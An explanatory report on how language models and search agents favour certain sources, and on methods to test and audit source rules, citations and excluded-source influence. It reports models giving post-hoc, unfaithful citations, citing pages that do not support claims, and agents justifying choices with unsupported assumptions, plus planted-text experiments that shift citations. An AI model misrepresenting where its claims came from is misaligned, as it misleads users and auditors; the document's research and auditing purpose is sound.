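The Decoder's *Google's "Preferred Sources" feature is a free pass for more garbage* objects to the whole idea. It argues that Google has tracked the quality of websites for decades and could favour good journalism without asking users to choose sources. On this view, the setting moves responsibility onto users, but very few will ever use it, and Google can treat everyone else as having accepted its defaults. The article adds that if European regulators ask about media pluralism, Google can say that users choose their own sources. It advises publishers to stop adding buttons that ask readers to select their sites, because the buttons make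 the setting look more important than it is.

The objection is partly persuasive, because most people leave default settings alone, so Google's own choice of sources matters far more than the feature does. It is stronger for AI answers, where the badge may not give even the few people who use the setting any more of the source they asked for. But the claim that Google benefits from spam because spam sites don't demand payment is speculation about motive. Google can also know which sites are good without knowing which of them a reader likes. Osborn presented the feature as a way for people to choose their local newspaper or a particular sports blog.

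*Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a Google test of a button beside AI Mode's citations that opens the user's list of preferred sources. The button may make the setting easier to find and lead more people to use it, but it doesn't change what choosing a site does.

### Preferences models already have

A user's preference is not the only one that affects an answer, because models favour some sources without being told to.

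Early research looked at how a source's text affects whether a model believes it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and counted how often the models sided with each. Relevance to the question mattered most. Models sided with a passage substantially more often when it opened with a line saying it was about the question, while scientific references and a neutral tone had little or even a negative effect. The models were given no web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment can't show whether they favoured particular publishers.

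For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of items with the same meaning, attributed them to different sources, and asked which was better. Several models consistently favoured certain news outlets, journals and shops. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another.

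Some of these preferences are sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Others seem to arise only from how the source is named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the organisation's name, but only 53% when given its handle on X. Developers who write preference rules should therefore name sources the same way the search results do.

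Asking a model which sources it prefers does not reliably show which ones it will choose. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated rankings of sources matched their choices well in some cases and poorly in others.

These were mostly controlled tests with prepared items. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 agents as they searched the real web for products, hotels and research papers. It compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

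Agents often selected a worse item from a favoured site over a better one from a disfavoured site. Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across agents and subjects). It did so 2% of the time with the sites reversed, and 19% of the time when both items came from neutral sites. Some of this may reflect differences in quality that the requirements missed, since the items were not identical. But hiding the site names and addresses weakened the preferences, so the source's identity accounts for at least part of them.

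Models may learn these preferences as a shortcut. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with the name of an invented shop. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the products were equally good. They chose it about half the time when it had the better product in half the examples. This balanced training also removed an existing preference for Amazon, which suggests that developers can reduce a preference by changing the training examples.

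### Which source wins a conflict

A preference matters most when two sources disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. The people and sources were fictional, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge from training. The study measured how much adding a source to each table changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users.

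The models' preference for the government's table was easy to overturn. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government's. The same happened when two different users each posted the table. When the researchers showed that table once and named both users above it, the models still favoured the government's. They were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it.

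Search results often repeat text. If three websites copy the same mistaken post about semaglutide, an agent may read the mistake three times and the FDA label once. Merging the copies before the model reads them should help, although Schuster and colleagues note that duplicates are much harder to find on real pages than in their tables. They also trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preference.

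### Whether instructions override these preferences

Telling a model to ignore the source has little effect. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. An instruction not to favour any outlet barely reduced the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. In Song and colleagues' shopping test, telling five models that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price changed their choices by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues' instruction to weigh credibility and disregard repetition had more effect, but usually did not restore the original order of sources.

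Instructions that name something to favour are more effective. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. But most of those sellers are little known, so the instruction had no strong existing preference to overcome. Song and colleagues tested a harder case, in which models already favoured one shop. When they told the models that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap, choices of the favoured shop fell by 7.4 to 22.5 points. But that claim may be false, and a developer who used it would be replacing one unsupported assumption with another.

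"Prefer the FDA" is closer to the instructions that worked, because it names a source to favour. It also helps that many models probably favour the FDA already. "Prefer this new specialist clinic" may need more than a sentence in the prompt, such as a bonus in the ranking. In the earlier test of a trusted-domain list, most citations still went to other sites, which is another reason not to rely on a prompt alone.

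### Weighting sources by reliability

Instead of naming favourites, a developer can estimate how reliable each source is and weight it accordingly. In the simplest version, a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, and a source is right with probability *p*. If the sources make mistakes independently, the best weight for each one is

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the system picks the answer with the larger total.

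A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker sources (1.69 together) can't outvote the stronger one, but three can (2.54). Under a strict order, the stronger source would win however many others disagreed. If the three weaker sources all copied the same article, though, they should count as one, and the stronger source should win.

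Estimating *p* is the difficult part. A developer can use published ratings, which have the biases discussed earlier, or check how often a source agrees with others. Agreement is a risky measure because sites that copy one another will agree even when they are wrong. One source may also need several values of *p* because reliability varies by subject.

Systems can consider a source's reliability when they retrieve text or when they write. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 framework by Hwang and colleagues that uses reliability to guide retrieval. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Pan and colleagues trained models to take credibility into account as they write.

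A research agent can also use reliability to decide what to search for next. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scores relevance and source credibility separately, each from 1 to 5. If a page is relevant and credible, the agent looks for more from similar sources. If it is relevant but doubtful, the agent checks the claim against authoritative sources. With a single combined score, a relevant page from a poor source could get the same total as a reliable page that barely addresses the question.

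VeriTrace beat the strongest comparable system by 1.83 percentage points overall on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. VeriTrace has several other new features, including ways to revise its plan, so the gain doesn't show how much the credibility scores helped.

### "According to" prompts

A preference can also apply to what a model learned in training. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions would make models quote more of the Wikipedia text they had memorised. The models had no pages to read.

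To measure this, they created the QUIP-Score. The software takes every run of 25 consecutive characters in the answer, about five words, and checks whether it appears anywhere in the chosen collection of text:

QUIP-Score = (runs found in the collection) / (all runs in the answer).

An answer of 124 characters has 100 such runs. If 34 of them appear in Wikipedia, it scores 0.34, or 34%.

Across the models tested, the best prompt raised the score by 5% to 105% of its starting value and usually maintained or improved accuracy. ChatGPT's gains were modest. "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised its score from 32.8% to 34.3% on a set of real search questions, and from 24.1% to 26.5% on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". Prompts that told models not to use Wikipedia left the score unchanged or lowered it, so the models were responding to the instruction's meaning and not just its length.

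Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, but a random sample of other documents scored 17.0%, because common phrases appear everywhere. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the answer came from Wikipedia. The score is useful for comparing answers to the same questions with and without the instruction. It also misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence from Wikipedia.

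Higher scores went with fewer false statements. People checked 50 answers in each of four score bands and found made-up content in 20% of answers in the lowest band and 6% in the highest. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) extended the idea by training models to quote from a trusted collection, and measured the quoting with the same score.

### Testing a preference by swapping labels

When an assistant is told to prefer the FDA and then cites it, the assistant may be following the rule, or the FDA page may simply have been the best source. A label swap distinguishes these explanations by changing the source named on a text while keeping the content the same.

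1. Write two passages that answer a question equally well but differently. One might say that patients reach the full dose in 16 weeks, the other in 20. The drug should be fictional, so that the model can't recognise the right answer.
2. Label one passage as coming from the FDA and the other as coming from a newspaper. Change the web addresses and any mention of the source in the text.
3. Ask the question, then swap the labels and ask again.
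4. Repeat both versions with the passages in the opposite order, because models may favour whichever comes first.
5. Subtract the share of choices that went to the newspaper label from the share that went to the FDA label.

A model that ignores the labels should score about zero. Song and colleagues ran this test without any preference rule, using sites that each agent already favoured or avoided. In all three subjects, all 12 agents chose the same item more often when it carried the favoured label, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

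For this reason, a compliance test also needs runs without the rule. Suppose that with the rule, the model follows the FDA label in 80 of 100 runs and the newspaper in 20, and that without the rule it follows the label in 65 and the newspaper in 35. The gap is 60 points with the rule and 30 without it, so the rule accounts for only half of the apparent compliance. A harder test is to tell the model to prefer the newspaper and see whether it can go against its existing preference.

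A tester also can't tell which meaning of "prefer" the model has adopted when the passages are equally good, because all three meanings favour the FDA. To tell them apart, the tester has to make the FDA passage gradually worse.

| FDA-labelled passage | Strict order | Weighted ranking | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | FDA | FDA | FDA |
| Slightly worse | FDA | Usually FDA | Newspaper |
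| Much worse | FDA | Usually newspaper | Newspaper |
| Silent | Newspaper | Newspaper | Newspaper |

The point at which the model switches roughly shows how large a bonus it is applying. The test only covers how the model chooses between passages it has already received, so a system could pass and still never search the FDA's website.

Ordinary use is harder to interpret when the preferred source doesn't cover every question. If the FDA covers 60 of 100 test questions and the assistant relies on it for 48 of those 60, a compliance rate of 48% would be misleading, because the rate is 80% on the questions where the preference could apply. For the other 40, relying on another source is correct under all three meanings, so the tester should check those answers separately to see whether the assistant mentions that the FDA had nothing on the question.

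A model may also favour a source that lacks the information the user needs. In Song and colleagues' shopping test, users set a price limit, but the product pages didn't give a price. Five models still chose the favoured shop 69% to 96% of the time, and agents sometimes justified this by saying that the shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both pages, choices of the favoured shop fell by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. An assistant that prefers the FDA could similarly assume that a drug is safe in pregnancy because an FDA page doesn't mention a risk.

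Answers are harder to score when the preferred source is outdated. Suppose the FDA passage is from 2019 and a 2026 newspaper article reports that the agency has since changed its advice. Under a strict order, the model should give the old advice, but most users would want the new advice, so a tester who marks the newspaper answer as a violation would be penalising good judgement. In the main test, both passages should carry the same date, because otherwise the model may be responding to age rather than source. The tester can then make the FDA passage older in a separate set of runs. Before the tester scores those runs, whoever wrote the rule has to decide which answer is right, and could add that decision to the rule: "Prefer the FDA, unless a newer source reports that its advice has changed."

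## Checking citations and retrieval records

A label swap shows how a model treats sources in a prepared test. Once a system is in use, its operator also needs to check its answers to real questions. An audit does this by comparing the citations in each answer and the records of what the tools retrieved with the source rule.

### The audit in seven steps

1. Freeze the rule. Write down the version that applied when the system answered, including how it treats subdomains, copies and undated pages. An auditor who decides these points later may choose whatever makes the system look better.
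2. Collect the addresses of the cited sources and the consulted sources in two separate lists.
3. Resolve redirects and copies. Follow each address to the page it leads to, and check whether a permitted page reprints text from an excluded one.
4. Test each source against the rule, and mark it as permitted, excluded or undecided.
5. Split the answer into claims. "Ozempic is a weekly injection that can cause nausea" contains two claims, and a source may support only one of them.
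6. Check whether a permitted source supports each claim. Start with the source the answer cites, then try the other permitted sources the model consulted.
7. Flag every claim that no permitted source supports, and note whether an excluded source supports it.

A flagged claim isn't always a violation. If only a pharmacy's blog supports the claim, it probably came from the blog. If nothing the model consulted supports it, the model may have learned it in training. A closed-corpus rule forbids using such knowledge, but an ordinary search allowlist does not.

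### Three violation rates

An operator can count violations by source, by claim or by answer:

- per source = excluded sources consulted / all sources consulted
- per claim = claims that only an excluded source supports / all claims that need a source
- per answer = answers with at least one violation of either kind / all answers

Suppose a prompt tells an assistant to use only the five health domains, and the operator audits 20 answers about semaglutide. The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant consulted 200 sources, including six excluded ones. The answers make 300 claims that need a source, and 36 of them have no permitted support. Of those 36, 12 have support only from an excluded source, and the other 24 have no support in any consulted source. All the violations are in four of the 20 answers.

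| Rate | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per source | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Per claim | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Per answer | 4 of 20 | 20% |

Under a closed-corpus rule, the other 24 claims would also count, and the per-claim rate would be 12%.

If the assistant cited just one of the six excluded sources, an audit that checked only citations would find a violation in one answer out of 20.

An agent could halve its per-source rate by opening another 200 permitted pages, without committing any fewer violations. The per-answer rate, by contrast, rises with the number of sources read. If each source has an independent 3% chance of being excluded, an answer based on *n* sources has a 1 − 0.97^*n* chance of including at least one excluded source, which is 26% for ten sources and 95% for a hundred. Per-answer rates are therefore comparable only between systems that consult similar numbers of sources.

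A small audit that finds no violations is also weak evidence of compliance. Even if all 20 answers had followed the rules, the true share of answers that break them could plausibly be as high as 14%.

### What the providers' records contain

OpenAI returns its list of sources only if the developer asks for it. The list contains addresses but not the text the model received. This is one reason the forum report of blocked domains in 13 of 213 tests was hard to interpret. The list also includes data feeds that have no web domain, so the auditor can't classify these feeds unless the rule mentions them.

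Other parts of OpenAI's record may be incomplete. The entry for a search usually, but not always, includes the query. Only reasoning models can open pages or search within them, so an auditor shouldn't expect records of page visits for other models.

Anthropic returns the address, title and last-updated date of each search result, along with the content in encrypted form. The developer can't read this content but can send it back for Claude to read again in a later turn. An auditor could ask Claude to quote it, but would then be relying on the model under audit. Each citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited text, which may be enough to confirm a dose but too short to include an exception two sentences later.

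In newer versions of the tool, Claude writes code to filter the search results, and the response includes both the original results and the code's output by default. In the latest version, a developer can set `response_inclusion` to "excluded", which removes the code's searches and their results from the response. The code's output remains, but if it contains only extracted text, an auditor may not be able to tell which pages the text came from. The default setting is therefore better for answers that will be audited.

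The full record may list pages that Claude never read but that can still affect the answer. If code averages the price of semaglutide across ten pages and one is on an excluded site, that page affects the average even though Claude never reads it.

### Which logs to keep

Because the providers' records have these gaps, operators should keep their own logs. A useful log contains:

- the source rule, the filters sent with each request, and the prompts given to the lead agent and its subagents
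- every query, result address and redirect, and every attempt that failed or that a filter blocked
- the text each agent received, including the output of any code, with the time
- the subagents' reports and any notes saved to memory
- the final answer, its citations and the version of the model

Anthropic's service returns the usual status code for success even when a search fails, and puts the error inside the response. A log that stores only the status code would therefore record the failed search as successful.

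The most useful part of a retrieval record is the text the agents received, because web pages change and disappear. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine AI search systems, but about 15% of the source pages were unreadable because they were paywalled or missing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by taking the documents from each system's log instead of downloading them again.

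Stored text may include patient records or articles the operator has no licence to keep. Where that is a concern, the operator can instead store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The operator can use the hash to check whether a page has changed since the agent read it, but can't recover the old version from it.

### What a user can check from the answer alone

A user without access to the logs can still open the citations and check their addresses against the rule. One Reddit link proves that an answer broke a rule against citing Reddit, but the system may have used Reddit even if no link appears.

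*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A page about Wegovy, which is semaglutide for weight loss, may support a statement about dosage but be the wrong source for someone who takes Ozempic for diabetes. Whether a source exists is the easiest of these questions to answer and the least informative. For their consulting benchmark, Asthana and colleagues therefore had a second expert check that each cited source existed, that it supported the claim, and that the task allowed it.

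A user with little time should start with numbers and with important claims that have no citation. Searching the web for a distinctive phrase may reveal that the assistant copied it from an excluded site. Asking the assistant which sources it used is less helpful, because the reply is also generated text and may not match the retrieval record.

### How often citations support the claims

Several audits have measured how often a cited page supports the claim attached to it. They cover the claim-checking steps of a source audit, but not whether each source was permitted.

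SourceCheckup, one of the earlier tools, checks whether the references in medical answers support each statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article by the tool's developers, reports that 30% of the statements made by GPT-4 with retrieval, the most advanced model they tested, were unsupported.

Models newer than GPT-4 have similar problems. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. Their software extracted each claim and its citation and downloaded the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

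| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately.

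Parts of the method may make the models look worse. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The sample may be smaller than the 130 queries described in the paper, because every model's rate of completed reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model.

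*DeepTRACE* covers public products, including Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT, on 303 questions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues built two tables for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One table marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. They then calculated

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations,

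citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all supporting pairs of statement and source.

In the paper's example, an answer has ten supporting pairs and seven citations, four of which are accurate. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

An auditor can easily adapt these tables to a source rule by deleting the columns for excluded sources from the support table and looking for statements that have no support left. The per-claim violation rate counts these statements.

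In August 2025, citation accuracy for the systems' deep-research modes ranged from 50.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity.

The Perplexity result is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Its average answer had about six citations, of which 58%, or three or four, were accurate. But if 97.5% of its roughly seven relevant statements were unsupported, an average answer had almost no supported ones. Most of the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements that the researchers classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another. The method is therefore more useful than the exact scores.

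### Errors passed between agents

When several agents write a report, auditing the final text can reveal an unsupported claim but not which agent introduced it. Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors through three open-source research systems. In each, searcher agents or tools collect and condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

Their method compares each sentence with what the agent received, not with the whole web:

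1. Find the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. Set aside passages that arrived without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Check whether the sentence has a citation. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations the sentence carries over. If they don't support the whole sentence, its citations are insufficient.

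If the sentence passes, the software moves back to the agent that supplied the passages and repeats the test.

One researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI in the United States, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. It cited a PwC press release, which supports the $1 billion but doesn't contain the percentage. The 0.5% came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article, neither of which the agent cited. If a rule had excluded LinkedIn, an auditor who checked only the cited address would have missed the violation. An auditor who compared the claim with the press release would have noticed that the percentage was missing, and could then have found the LinkedIn post in the log of the agent's input.

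Of the three systems, Nvidia's AI-Q ranked highest on the benchmark Hirsch and colleagues used. Across 20 tasks, they found errors in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from its researcher component, compared with 30.9% for its orchestrator. Only 3.8% of excerpts taken from single pages were wrong. Yet the tracing method attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator.

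One reason for the difference is that not everything a researcher writes reaches the report. The method probably contributes too, because it works backward from the end and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled the same claim, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. A developer who fixed only the orchestrator might then find more errors from the researcher.

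Hirsch and colleagues also tested two fixes on 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes raised the share to 69.7%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so these gains are promising but uncertain.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

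A citation can pass every check so far and still misrepresent where a claim came from. In another of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, an orchestrator cited a Japanese study of what people would pay for safer food and added two details that weren't in its input. Some of this information was on the cited page, but the researchers suspect it came from the model's prior knowledge. An auditor who opened the page might have accepted those details as properly sourced.

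*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is also faithful if the model retrieved the source and the source helped cause the model to make the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany based only on its training, then cites a retrieved page that supports the statement. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the paper calls this post-rationalisation.

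Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite documents. They took short phrases from its answers, added them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

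Part of the last figure may be unrelated to the added words. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with smaller models, they added a control in which they planted nothing. Counting citations anywhere in the answer, they found that their base model cited the altered document 79% to 90% of the time. But the model had already cited these documents before they were altered, so the rate without planted words was 100%. Counting only citations attached to the original claim avoids most of this problem, and by that count planted words still drew some citations away. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the selected statement, so their 55% may be less distorted, but they had no control to confirm it.

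Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared a base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents was clearly more faithful than the base model, and the test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. Khan and Bhuyan gave all four models the same passages, so they didn't test how the agents cite when they do their own searches.

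van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They changed internal values during a run to find the parts that affect whether the model adds a citation. Its decisions relied heavily on shortcuts, such as whether the answer and the document referred to the same person or thing. This may help explain why a few planted words can move a citation.

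Neither a correct citation nor a faithful one shows that an excluded source had no influence on the answer. Checking for that influence requires a causal test, which involves changing or removing the excluded source and seeing whether the answer changes.

### When the checker is wrong

Most large audits use a language model to decide whether a source supports a claim, because people are too slow. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 such decisions. The model can miss an unsupported claim or flag a supported one, and both mistakes distort the measured violation rate.

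Checkers' agreement with people varies considerably between studies. The checker in *DeepTRACE* had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgements on 100 support decisions. Hirsch and colleagues' checker chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on five classification tasks about citation failures. These tasks differ, so a checker that does well on one may do worse on another.

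People also disagree about how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 45 of the 46 claims that one annotator identified as unsupported. In another sample, it also flagged 12 claims that a different annotator considered supported. The study attributes this to GPT-5.2's stricter treatment of overstated claims. The operator should therefore decide before an audit whether a page that says semaglutide lowers the risk of heart attacks supports the claim that it "prevents heart attacks".

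A larger model may not be better at checking citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no statistically clear differences in how well they judged factual support. Six language models supplied labels for this test, so a mistake they all made could be in the answer key.

A vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that if each model defines support differently, a majority vote still isn't based on ground truth. It recommends comparing the checker's judgments with reliable reference labels instead.

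With such labels, an operator can estimate how far the checker has distorted the result. Let *d* be the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. If *u* is the true share of unsupported claims, then

share flagged = *d* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*),

and therefore

*u* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the invented semaglutide audit, the checker flagged 36 of 300 claims, or 12%, as unsupported by any permitted source. Suppose a comparison with human labels shows that it catches 90% of such claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Then about 25 claims, or 8%, are actually unsupported. Around 14 of the 36 flags are false alarms, and the checker missed two or three unsupported claims.

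The operator should choose claims for human labelling at random, including some that the checker accepted, because labelling only the flagged claims can't show what the checker missed. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which flags are wrong, so a person should read the source before the operator removes a claim or reports a violation.

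## Testing whether an excluded source influenced the answer

To find out whether an excluded source changed an answer, a tester has to run the system again without the source or with a different version of it, because citation checks and retrieval logs can't show this.

### Noninterference

The strictest way to follow a rule against a source is to give answers that don't depend on its content at all. Suppose a hospital's assistant must not use Reddit. Imagine every possible version of Reddit, including one with no posts about semaglutide, while the question and the permitted sources stay the same. If the assistant follows the rule perfectly, the probability of each possible answer is the same under every version. For a question *q*, permitted sources *S*, and any two versions *x* and *y* of the excluded source,

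*P*(answer | *q*, *S*, *x*) = *P*(answer | *q*, *S*, *y*).

According to SRI, the research institute whose scientists developed the theory, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for computers that hold secret information.

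The definition doesn't rule out second-hand content, because it keeps the permitted sources fixed. If a PubMed paper quotes Reddit posts, the quotations stay the same in every version, and the assistant may use them. Someone who wants to exclude the quotations has to vary them along with the excluded source.

A single run can prove that an assistant opened reddit.com, because the visit appears in the log. But noninterference concerns what happens under two versions of a source, so one answer can't confirm or refute it. An assistant that writes "semaglutide can cause nausea" may have relied on Reddit, or it may have written the same sentence without it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that a safety property forbids a system from doing particular things, but that a list of forbidden behaviours can't capture a security property. Language models can also give different answers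 to the same question, so a tester needs many runs under each version.

A tester can't try every possible version of Reddit, so they try a few. A reliable difference in the answers disproves noninterference, but finding no difference doesn't prove it.

### Removing the source

The most direct test is to run the system with the source and then without it. The tester needs the question, all the prompts, and saved copies of the pages, because the live web could change between runs. Both runs should start from the beginning of the task. If a Reddit thread led the agent to search for a particular side effect, removing the thread just before the agent writes its answer would miss that influence.

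Before the runs, the tester also chooses what to compare, such as whether the answer mentions that semaglutide makes coffee taste odd. Suppose 38 of 100 answers mention this when the thread is available, and 6 of 100 do when it isn't available. The difference is 32 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the thread almost certainly had an effect.

Small effects are much harder to detect. If about half the answers mention something, the tester needs about 770 runs with the source and 770 without it to bring the margin of error down to five points. Choosing a feature that rarely varies without the source makes an effect easier to detect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether text inserted into a model's reasoning changes its answers. The study used 50 questions whose answers nearly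 always included a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. Across 100 runs per question, three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time on average. When the researchers inserted a reason to leave it out, the rate fell by 56 to 93 points, far more than chance could explain.

Removing a source can also fail to reveal its influence when another excluded source contains the same claim. If the tester removes the Reddit thread but leaves an archived copy, the coffee claim may still appear. The tester should first remove all the excluded sources together, then one at a time to find which ones influenced the answer.

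Deleting a page shortens the context and moves the other pages, which alone could change the answer. A separate set of runs that deletes an irrelevant page of similar length instead can show how large that effect is.

Removing a source also can't reveal influence through training, because a model that learned the coffee claim from old Reddit posts may repeat it either way. Testing for that influence would require a model whose training sources can be separated, such as SILO or FlexOlmo.

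### Altering its facts

A source can affect an answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a Reddit thread and the FDA label both give semaglutide's starting dose as 0.25 mg. The assistant would give the same dose with or without the thread. But if the thread gave 0.5 mg, the assistant might repeat that figure or warn that the sources disagree.

To test for this, the tester copies the thread and changes only the dose, everywhere it appears. The tester then runs the assistant many times with each version and compares how often the answers contain 0.5 mg, 0.25 mg or a warning. The comparison matters because the assistant may sometimes give the wrong dose by mistake.

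If the dose in the answer doesn't change, the assistant may have ignored the thread, or it may have read the thread and rejected the false figure because the FDA label or its training contradicted it. Using a fictional drug, as in a label swap, rules out training as the reason for the rejection. The test also covers only the facts the tester altered, so an assistant could ignore the thread's dose but still use the thread to decide which side effects to list first.

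### Planting a false detail

Random variation matters much less if the tester plants a detail the model would almost never write by chance. For example, the tester could add to a saved Reddit thread that 41 members of a coffee club in Ellerwick, an invented town, had noticed the odd taste. The tester then asks about semaglutide and coffee and searches the answers for "Ellerwick". The tester also asks a few times without the planted detail to check that the name doesn't appear anyway. If the name appears in even one answer with the detail planted, the thread almost certainly influenced that answer.

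The tester can also search the agent's notes, search queries and subagents' reports for the name. If "Ellerwick" appears in a subagent's report but not in the answer, the tester knows where the excluded text entered the system. The detail should be harmless, and the tester should put it only in saved copies, because a false claim on the live web could mislead other people.

A model can use a thread without repeating its most distinctive detail, so the tester should first measure how often the detail appears when Reddit is allowed. If it appears in 60% of those answers, its absence from many answers produced with Reddit excluded is some evidence that the model didn't use the thread. If it appears in only 2%, the tester needs a detail more relevant to the question. Checking for even a well-chosen detail can miss paraphrases, and a model told not to use Reddit may still repeat the claim while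 omitting the name.

### Estimating the effect of each passage

A tester who doesn't know which source to suspect can estimate the effect of every passage at once. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this that needs the model, the question, the text in the model's context, and its answer.

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Create several versions of the context, each with a random selection of the parts left out. The researchers found that 32 versions can be enough.
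3. For each version, calculate *p*, the probability that the model would write the original answer, and convert it to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts these values from which parts were present. Each part's weight in the formula is its score.

The result is a list of scores, which are high for the parts that made the answer more likely. In an example about the weather in Antarctica with a 98-sentence context, 32 versions were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution because it identifies what caused a statement, whereas corroborative attribution identifies what supports it, as an ordinary citation should. If a model misreads a Reddit post, a citation check may find no support for the resulting claim, but ContextCite can still identify the post.

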